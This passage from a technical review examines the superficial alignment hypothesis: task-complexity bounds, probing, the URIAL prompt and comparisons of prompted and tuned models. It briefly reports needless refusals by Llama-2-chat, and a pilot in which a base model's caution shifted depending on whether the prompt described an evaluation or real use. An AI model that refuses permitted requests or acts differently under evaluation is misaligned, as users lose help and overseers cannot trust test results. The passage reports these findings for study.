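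Other critics tried to measure how much of tuning is superficial. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) defines superficial knowledge as whatever a base model could gain from changing only its output layer, the last step that turns internal activations into token probabilities. For a 7B model, this change reduced measured toxicity and harmfulness to the level of a tuned model. It raised accuracy on maths problems by only 10.3 points, to 14.0%, and left the model behind the tuned one on TruthfulQA.

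These results rule out the claim that a handful of examples is always enough, but they don't show where the extra skill came from. A model that improves with 7,000 maths examples may be learning to reason, or it may be learning to apply more reliably the reasoning it already had. The original hypothesis doesn't define "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely enough to distinguish these two explanations.

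### Counting the bits

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace those words with a quantity. A task $T$ consists of possible inputs, how often each occurs, and a rule for scoring the outputs. The complexity of the task at score $\delta$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches that score:

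$$C(T_\delta)=\min_P\{\text{len}(P):\text{score}_T(P)\ge\delta\}$$

A program that solves 90% of grade-school maths problems from scratch would presumably be very long, because it would have to understand English as well as do arithmetic. The conditional complexity $C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$ is the length of the shortest program that may also use a language model with weights $\theta$, without counting those weights towards its length. The difference is the information that the model holds about the task:

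$$I(T_\delta;\theta)=C(T_\delta)-C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$$

In these terms, the hypothesis is that many useful tasks have a high complexity by themselves and a low one given a base model.

Nobody can compute the shortest program, but any working program sets an upper limit on its length. The team built such programs in three ways:

- A prompting program stores a compressed prompt, puts it before each question and leaves the weights unchanged.
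- A data program stores compressed training examples, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers.
- A parameter program stores the weights of a small LoRA adapter and adds them to the model.

For prompts and training examples, the language model itself is the compressor. A token to which the model assigns probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2p$ bits to store, so a token with a 50% probability takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about 10. Text that the model would nearly have written itself therefore takes very few bits, and most of the bits go to tokens the model rated unlikely.

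Without adaptation, the three base models, SmolLM3 3B and Olmo 3 at 7B and 32B, solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the 32B model to 72.2%. If it was a prompting program, as the shortest ones usually were, the script alone took up 3,704 of those bits. Gaining another 6.2 points, to reach 78.4%, took a program about 275 times as large, at about 1.2 million bits, or 151 kilobytes. Larger programs barely improved on that score. On English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised the 7B model's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 22.6 to 34.4.

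For comparison, the first stage of pretraining for Olmo 3 7B used 5.93 trillion tokens, about 24 terabytes of text. Pretraining is also essential. The best program the team found for the 7B model solved 1.1% of the maths problems when it started from random weights, compared with 67.6% when it started from the base model.

Post-training (all the tuning stages together) made high scores much easier to reach. Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed a program of about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) to get their best maths score from Olmo 3 7B's base model, and about 25 million bits (3.1 megabytes) to get their best IFEval score. With the post-trained model, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly helped, and the paper concludes that less than a kilobyte can be enough. The gap was far larger for SmolLM3, whose base model reached its best maths score only with a program of 6.2 gigabytes, roughly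 the size of a full new set of weights. Post-training also raised that score from 58.4% to 82.8%.

The last result is the hardest to reconcile with a strong version of the hypothesis. A program for the post-trained model can be short partly because post-training has already added information to the weights, which the program's length doesn't include. The team found no program of any length that raised SmolLM3's base model to 82.8%, so they can't say how much information the extra 24 points required. The post-training data for both model families also included examples made for GSM8K and IFEval, which the team says may partly explain why the post-trained models needed such short programs.

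Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue that their definition answers the critics. Raghavendra and colleagues showed that scores keep rising with more data, but this is consistent with the definition if a higher score is a different target that may need more bits. Chen and colleagues changed only the output layer. That method needed a longer program to reach a lower score than other methods did, so their test underestimates how much a small change can do.

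Both replies are reasonable, but they make the hypothesis harder to refute. Whether a model counts as superficially adapted now depends on the thresholds for a short program and a high score, and the paper deliberately sets neither. The program lengths are only upper limits, so shorter programs may exist. The team also couldn't estimate how complex the tasks are when no model is given, so $I(T_\delta;\theta)$ remains unmeasured.

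A program's length also doesn't reflect how long it runs. A program could contain a few hundred maths problems, a way to check the answers, and an instruction to run reinforcement learning for a week. It might take up only a few kilobytes, yet the model could learn a great deal while it ran. A short program therefore shows that a developer needs to supply little information, but the model may still change a lot.

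### Using what the model already represents

A model can also contain the information for a correct answer and fail to use it. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, November 2026) examined how post-training affects this in six base models and their post-trained versions. It compared each model's answers with the results of linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from the model's internal activations. If a probe is right where the model's answer is wrong, the model contains the information but doesn't use it in the answer.

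One test used negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model. The base models of Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B also answered perfectly, but several other base models did not. Laubrock's sensitivity measure, $d'$, can be converted into how often a model rates a true statement as more likely to be true than a false one, where chance is 50%. The figure was about 71% for the OLMo 2 7B base model and 27% for the Apertus 1.5 8B base model, which therefore ranked the statements mostly the wrong way round. After SFT, the figures rose to 99% and nearly 100%, respectively. SFT evidently taught these models to take account of "not" when they answered, rather than facts such as where Bokaro is.

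In a second test, models had to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes again separated the texts well, but the models' answers were often near chance or worse. Post-training tended to do harm, lowering the answers' sensitivity in 14 of 18 comparisons. On textbook summaries, for example, Gemma 3 12B fell from 88% to 68%.

Laubrock copied internal activations from one checkpoint into another at chosen layers and positions to find where SFT acted. By the middle of the network, the change lay mainly at the positions after the text, where the model computes its answer. This fits the idea that post-training changes how a model uses its knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. But in OLMo 2, copying only the SFT model's activations for the negated statement, at layer 12 of 32, gave the base model 82% of the improvement, so SFT had changed how that model represented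 the statement. In Apertus, the same copying transferred at most 23% of the improvement.

Laubrock calls this partial support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. The change affects more than format, because it determines whether the answer is right. Yet it would barely affect a token count, since replacing "False" with "True" changes only one token.

Tuning examples can determine whether a model uses its knowledge well or badly. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, then repeated the tuning with about 2,000 added examples that correctly labelled news texts as written by a human or an AI. The added examples raised performance from about chance to 94% on separate newspaper texts and from about chance to 84% on textbook summaries, but performance on short chat messages fell to 34%. The model had learned to rely on signs of AI authorship in news that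 indicated human authorship in the chats.

This may be why the original SFT helped with negation and not with authorship. A search of OLMo 2's SFT data found 2,685 requests to judge whether statements were true or false, and none to judge whether an AI had written a text. However, the search relied on fixed patterns of words, and the 20,000 ordinary conversations didn't reproduce the harm done by the official SFT, so the cause of that harm is still unknown.

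## Prompting a base model to behave like an assistant

If tuning mostly brings out abilities that a base model already has, a well-written prompt might bring them out too. The developer puts instructions and example answers before the user's question and leaves the weights unchanged, an approach called in-context alignment. Lin and colleagues tried it on the base models in their six-aspect comparison, using a prompt they named URIAL ("Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment").

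### The URIAL prompt

URIAL puts the same 1,011 tokens (671 words) before every question. A system prompt adapted from Llama-2-chat's introduces a list of conversations between a person and an AI assistant. It instructs the assistant to give helpful, detailed and honest answers and allows it to refuse. Three example questions with answers follow. The user's question comes last, under the same heading as the example questions, so the most likely continuation is another answer in the same style.

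In one example, the user asks about types of renewable energy, and in another, how a detective can get a suspect to confess without violating their rights. Both answers open with a greeting, list numbered points and end by inviting more questions. In the third, the user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant declines and suggests talking to someone trusted or reporting the theft. Lin and colleagues modelled this style on ChatGPT and GPT-4, so URIAL's handwritten examples include some of the habits those models learned from preference training.

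The scores below compare URIAL with the bare template from the earlier ratings and with two other ways of choosing examples. One uses plain examples, which have short, basic answers. The other, retrieval, searches about 800,000 instruction-answer pairs for those closest to the user's question. All scores are for Llama-2-7B, on the same scale from 1 to 5 as before.

| Prompt | Helpfulness | Factuality | Engagement | Safety | Average of six ratings |
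|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare template | 3.05 | 3.14 | 3.09 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Plain examples | 3.32 | 3.56 | 3.23 | 1.97 | 3.18 |
| Retrieved examples | 3.98 | 4.00 | 4.02 | 2.17 | 3.72 |
| URIAL, three examples | 4.22 | 4.16 | 4.65 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| URIAL, eight examples | 4.08 | 4.09 | 4.61 | 4.97 | 4.37 |

Safety accounts for more than half of URIAL's lead over retrieved examples. Only URIAL had a system prompt, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of well-styled answers from the effect of written rules. URIAL also takes less compute to run than retrieval, because a developer can process the fixed text once and reuse the result for every question.

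The eight-example version adds one example each for maths, coding, poetry, procedures and safety. It raised Llama-2-7B's safety score from 4.29 to 4.97 but lowered every other rating, with depth falling the most.

A version with only the renewable energy example gave Llama-2-70B a safety score of 4.88, compared with 1.50 for the bare template. No example showed a refusal, so the written rules probably caused most of the improvement. The choice of examples seems to matter little, since a different set of three gave Mistral-7B an average of 4.64 instead of 4.63.

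### Prompted and tuned models on single questions

With URIAL, the Mistral-7B base model averaged 4.63, ahead of Mistral-7B-Instruct at 4.44, and Llama-2-70B averaged 4.74, ahead of Llama-2-70B-chat at 4.67. Llama-2-7B, a weaker base model, averaged 4.33 with URIAL, behind Llama-2-7B-chat at 4.47. Safety accounted for about 90% of that gap. The prompted model scored slightly higher on helpfulness, 4.22 to 4.10, but Llama-2-chat's needless refusals made it easier to beat on that measure.

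Annotators saw little difference between the prompted and tuned models, calling over 70% of the pairs a tie in both comparisons. On 100 prompts, they preferred the prompted Mistral model to the tuned one by 20.0% to 8.9%, and the prompted Llama-2-70B to the tuned one by 16.5% to 8.4%. With so few prompts, these leads could be partly chance, but the tuned models are unlikely to have been much better on these questions.

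Prompting can't erase knowledge, since it doesn't change the weights. The prompted Mistral base model correctly answered that Facebook had become Meta, a change that Mistral-7B-Instruct had denied. But Lin and colleagues don't recommend URIAL for coding, maths or agent tasks, which they expect to need tuning.

### Follow-up questions

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on more base models using MT-Bench. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores the answers out of 10. Each cell below gives the base model's score with URIAL, then the score of the developer's own tuned version.

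| Base model | First turn | Second turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 / 7.37 | 6.61 / 7.03 | 7.11 / 7.20 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 / 7.31 | 5.86 / 6.39 | 6.67 / 6.85 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 6.99 / 8.06 | 5.55 / 7.21 | 6.27 / 7.64 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 / 8.96 | 5.09 / 8.51 | 6.40 / 8.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 / 8.27 | 5.31 / 7.73 | 6.13 / 8.00 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 / 8.96 | 5.04 / 9.03 | 6.50 / 8.99 |

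The tuned version had the higher average score in all nine pairs the team tested. The prompted models came close only for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. For Llama-3-70B and GPT-4, the gap was about one point in the first turn and three to four points in the second.

Better tuning explains part of the wider gap between tuned and prompted base models in newer generations. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the tuned 70B model's first-turn score rose by 1.59 points, while the prompted base model's rose by only 0.10. The prompt may also suit some base models better than others. When Zhao and colleagues tried examples chosen for one base model on two others, the results were mixed.

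The second-turn problem comes largely from the prompt. URIAL's examples are all single exchanges, so they don't show that a second question can refer back to the first. Zhao and colleagues added a follow-up question and answer to each example, which raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44. When they instead kept the original examples and added three two-turn ones under a separate heading, Llama's score rose to 6.71 and Mistral-7B v0.2's rose from 5.55 to 6.31. This closed roughly half of the gap to the tuned versions. Adding six two-turn examples helped less than adding three.

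### Decoding settings and three simple rules

Some of URIAL's success comes from the method used to choose each token. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token (a temperature of 0) and used a repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. With these settings and no examples, Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn of MT-Bench, versus 7.00 with URIAL.

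The base model's score depended heavily on the temperature. With URIAL, its score was stable except at the highest temperature, and the tuned model did about equally well at every setting. Tuning therefore makes a model more reliable when its wording varies, an advantage that does not appear in a test at temperature 0.

Examples matter much more on AlpacaEval 2. Mistral-7B v0.2 had a length-controlled win rate of 2.9% with no examples, 12.0% with one and 14.9% with ten. The examples came from SkillMix, a set of high-quality machine-written answers. Good decoding settings alone can thus produce passable answers, but not competitive ones.

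Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, showed how simple some of the necessary changes are. They wrote three rules by hand and multiplied the base model's probability for each next token $w$ by a probability from the rules:

$$p(w\mid x)=\frac{p_{\text{base}}(w\mid x)\;p_{\text{rules}}(w\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The first rule makes the end-of-answer marker more likely as the answer grows. The second changes the probabilities of 15 tokens, including "I" and "should", which base models often used to begin needless refusals. The third penalises tokens that have already appeared.

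Llama-2-7B won 2.4% of comparisons with a version tuned on LIMA's roughly 1,000 examples, and 24.4% once the rules were added. This win rate fell to 10.4% without the ending rule, 14.3% without the repetition rule, and 16.3% without the token changes. Much of a base model's poor rating therefore comes from failing to stop and from repeating itself. Even with all the rules, the model lost about three comparisons in four, and many of its answers were coherent but not good.

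### Base models can already read instructions

Zhao and colleagues also changed which parts of URIAL's three examples the model saw. These are first-turn MT-Bench scores.

| Examples in the prompt | Mistral-7B v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Each question with another question's answer | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Questions with their own answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |

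Prompting with answers alone worked almost as well as prompting with complete question-and-answer pairs. With six examples, the complete pairs scored 0.41 points higher on Mistral and 0.83 higher on Llama. Mismatched pairs did worse than no examples, so the model does pick up how the questions and answers relate.

*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) introduced Response Tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning with the questions removed, so the model sees only the answers. Three students judged answers to 805 prompts. They found 5% of the Llama-3.1-8B base model's answers acceptable, compared with 97% after training on Alpaca answers alone and 99% after training on complete Alpaca question-answer pairs. With two other datasets, training on answers alone reached 87%, compared with 93% and 96% for complete pairs.

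Training on questions as well as answers mainly helps a model follow the details of a prompt. On InFoBench, which splits each prompt into separate requirements, the Llama base model met 36% of the requirements, the model trained on Alpaca's answers alone met 69%, and the model trained on full question-answer pairs met 77%. One prompt asked for keywords in brackets after each exam question, separated by semicolons, but the answers-only model put the keywords before the questions and used commas.

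Hewitt and colleagues found a similar result with Llama-2-7B. After training on LIMA's answers alone, the model won 43.3% of comparisons with a version trained on both questions and answers. To explain this, they tested whether the base model gives a question's own answer a higher probability than another question's answer. It did so 80.4% of the time, and the tuned model 77.4%. The base model could already match answers to questions, but it gave other continuations a higher probability than either answer.

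In a hypothetical example, a base model gives a probability of 3% to the right answer, 1% to a wrong answer that addresses a different question, and 96% to a list of further questions. If training on answers makes both answers 50 times more likely relative to the list, the right answer rises to about 51% and the wrong one to 17%. The right answer becomes the most likely output even though the training didn't teach the model which answer was right.

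Even training on one narrow task can make a base model follow other kinds of instructions. Llama-2-7B won 23.7% of comparisons with the LIMA-tuned version after training only on school maths problems, and 22.9% after training only on poems. When asked how US states got their names, the poetry-trained model explained in ordinary prose. Training on chess games didn't help, because the model answered almost everything with chess moves. Hewitt and colleagues warn developers to test a model tuned for one task as thoroughly as a general chatbot, since it may follow many other instructions.

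Refusals are harder to learn from answers alone. An and colleagues added 500 refusals to 1,000 Alpaca answers and measured how often the trained models refused unsafe requests. Gemma-2-9B refused 88% of them after training without questions and 92% after training with questions. The rates were 62% and 91% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 45% and 90% for Gemma-2-2B. An and colleagues' conclusion that answers-only training approaches ordinary SFT therefore holds in this test for Gemma-2-9B but not for the other two models. Models can learn to refuse without seeing harmful requests in training, although seeing them usually helps. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception when the 500 refusals were mixed with LIMA's answers instead, refusing 85% of unsafe requests after training without questions and 77% after training with them.

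### Prompting and tuning with the same examples

Official tuned models were trained on far more data than a prompt can hold. For a fairer comparison, Zhao and colleagues took examples from SkillMix and either put them in the prompt or fine-tuned the base model on them.

With up to 50 examples, prompting and tuning gave Mistral-7B v0.2 almost the same first-turn score. Only tuning could use more examples than that, and its score kept rising. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompting did better with 3 to 30 examples. Tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the best score from prompting, which used 20 to 30. A developer with a few dozen good examples therefore has little reason to tune a model for single questions.

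First-turn scores levelled off after 10 to 30 examples in the prompt, even though Llama-3.1-8B had room for about 250. Choosing examples carefully worked better than adding more. The team tried 100 candidates as a fourth URIAL example, and the best raised Llama-3.1-8B's first-turn score from 6.95 to 7.61, compared with 8.27 for the official tuned model. Because they chose it for its effect on MT-Bench questions, part of the gain may be specific to that benchmark. On AlpacaEval 2, the same example raised the win rate only from 7.28% to 8.61%.

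In the second turn, tuning did better than prompting with both models, even though the training examples contained no follow-up questions. Adding single-turn examples to the prompt lowered the score, eventually below that of the base model without a prompt. Zhao and colleagues think the prompted model copies the style of its examples too closely. URIAL also made a tuned model worse, lowering the first-turn score of Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 from 7.92 to 7.58 and its second-turn score from 7.18 to 6.48.

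### Newer base models have already seen assistant answers

Many recent base models are trained on assistant-style conversations before any tuning begins. After the main pretraining stage, Ettinger and colleagues trained the Olmo 3 base model on 100 billion tokens in a stage called midtraining. Tülu 3's SFT data made up 1.1% of those tokens, and the Flan collection made up 5.0%. The Tülu 3 part alone is about a million times as long as the URIAL prompt. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports that more and more mainstream models include instruction data at this stage.

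*FineInstructions* (2026) rewrites web documents as up to about 300 billion tokens of questions and answers, then pretrains models from scratch on this text. These models learn only by predicting the next token, so they are technically base models, but all their training text looks like SFT data.

Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models behave as if they have already been trained on instruction data. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that all of them work as chat models even without a template. One Qwen2.5-Math base model averaged 33.1% on five maths tests with the bare questions, 24.2% with Qwen's chat template and 7.9% with DeepSeek-R1's. The paper suggests that pretraining may have included questions joined directly to their answers. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) cites Qwen's technical report, according to which the pretraining data contained question-answer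 pairs written by tuned Qwen2 models. In the same paper's experiments, Llama 3 base models gave much less consistent answers. A good result from an unprompted Qwen base model may therefore partly reflect instruction data.

These models are still not finished assistants. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), the base models Qwen2.5-14B and InternLM2.5-20B scored 49.0% and 51.1% on IFEval. Olmo 3 7B scored 81.7% after SFT, though it is a different model. Qwen's IFEval replies averaged 5,600 tokens, so it probably often kept writing long after it had answered.

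*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a small pilot, found a similar gap in safety. It gave Olmo 3 7B's base and Instruct versions the same 20 items under three descriptions of the situation. The Instruct version refused 19 to 34 percentage points more often and gave harmful help 13 to 23 points less often. The base model refused about 11 points less often when the prompt described a safety evaluation than when it described real use. So the wording of a prompt can change how cautious a base model is, but the pilot was too small to estimate by how much and didn't test a prompt like URIAL.

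Instruction data in pretraining can't explain all of the earlier results. Hewitt and colleagues repeated their answers-only experiment on the February 2024 version of OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately included such data. The model won 43.7% of comparisons, about the same as Llama-2-7B. Base models may have learned to match answers to questions from ordinary web pages, such as Stack Exchange threads.

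### Which ratings a prompt recovers

On single, open-ended questions, a good prompt recovers nearly all of the clarity and engagement that tuning adds, and most of the helpfulness. It also recovers most of the safety score on openly harmful requests. The URIAL prompt raised Llama-2-70B's safety score from 1.50 to 4.96, close to the RLHF model's 5.00. But Lin and colleagues didn't test disguised harmful requests, and MT-Bench doesn't measure safety.

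Prompting also improves factuality, at least when GPT-4 rates it without checking sources. URIAL raised Llama-2-70B's factuality score from 3.78 to 4.65, compared with 4.54 for the RLHF model. In the biography tests described earlier, which checked each claim, the prompted base model also did better on the share of supported claims, but not on the number of true ones.

The largest losses are in tasks that need exact answers. The table compares the MT-Bench scores of prompted and tuned models by question type, averaged over both turns.

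| Type of question | Llama-3-70B: URIAL / tuned | Llama-3.1-8B: URIAL / tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 8.55 / 9.60 | 8.00 / 8.60 |
| Humanities | 8.00 / 10.00 | 9.00 / 9.80 |
| Writing | 8.10 / 9.80 | 7.60 / 9.20 |
| Role-play | 7.25 / 9.30 | 6.95 / 9.00 |
| Reasoning | 4.95 / 6.25 | 3.95 / 5.70 |
| Coding | 4.35 / 7.85 | 4.35 / 6.40 |
| Maths | 3.80 / 7.35 | 3.25 / 6.50 |
| Extracting information | 6.20 / 9.75 | 5.95 / 8.78 |

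The tuned Llama-3-70B leads by about 3.5 points on coding, maths and extraction, but by only 1.05 on science and technology. Tuning data for maths and code probably accounts for much of this gap, since performance on such tasks keeps improving with more examples. The repetition penalty may also hurt the prompted models, because code reuses variable names, maths reuses numbers, and extraction copies words from the user's text.
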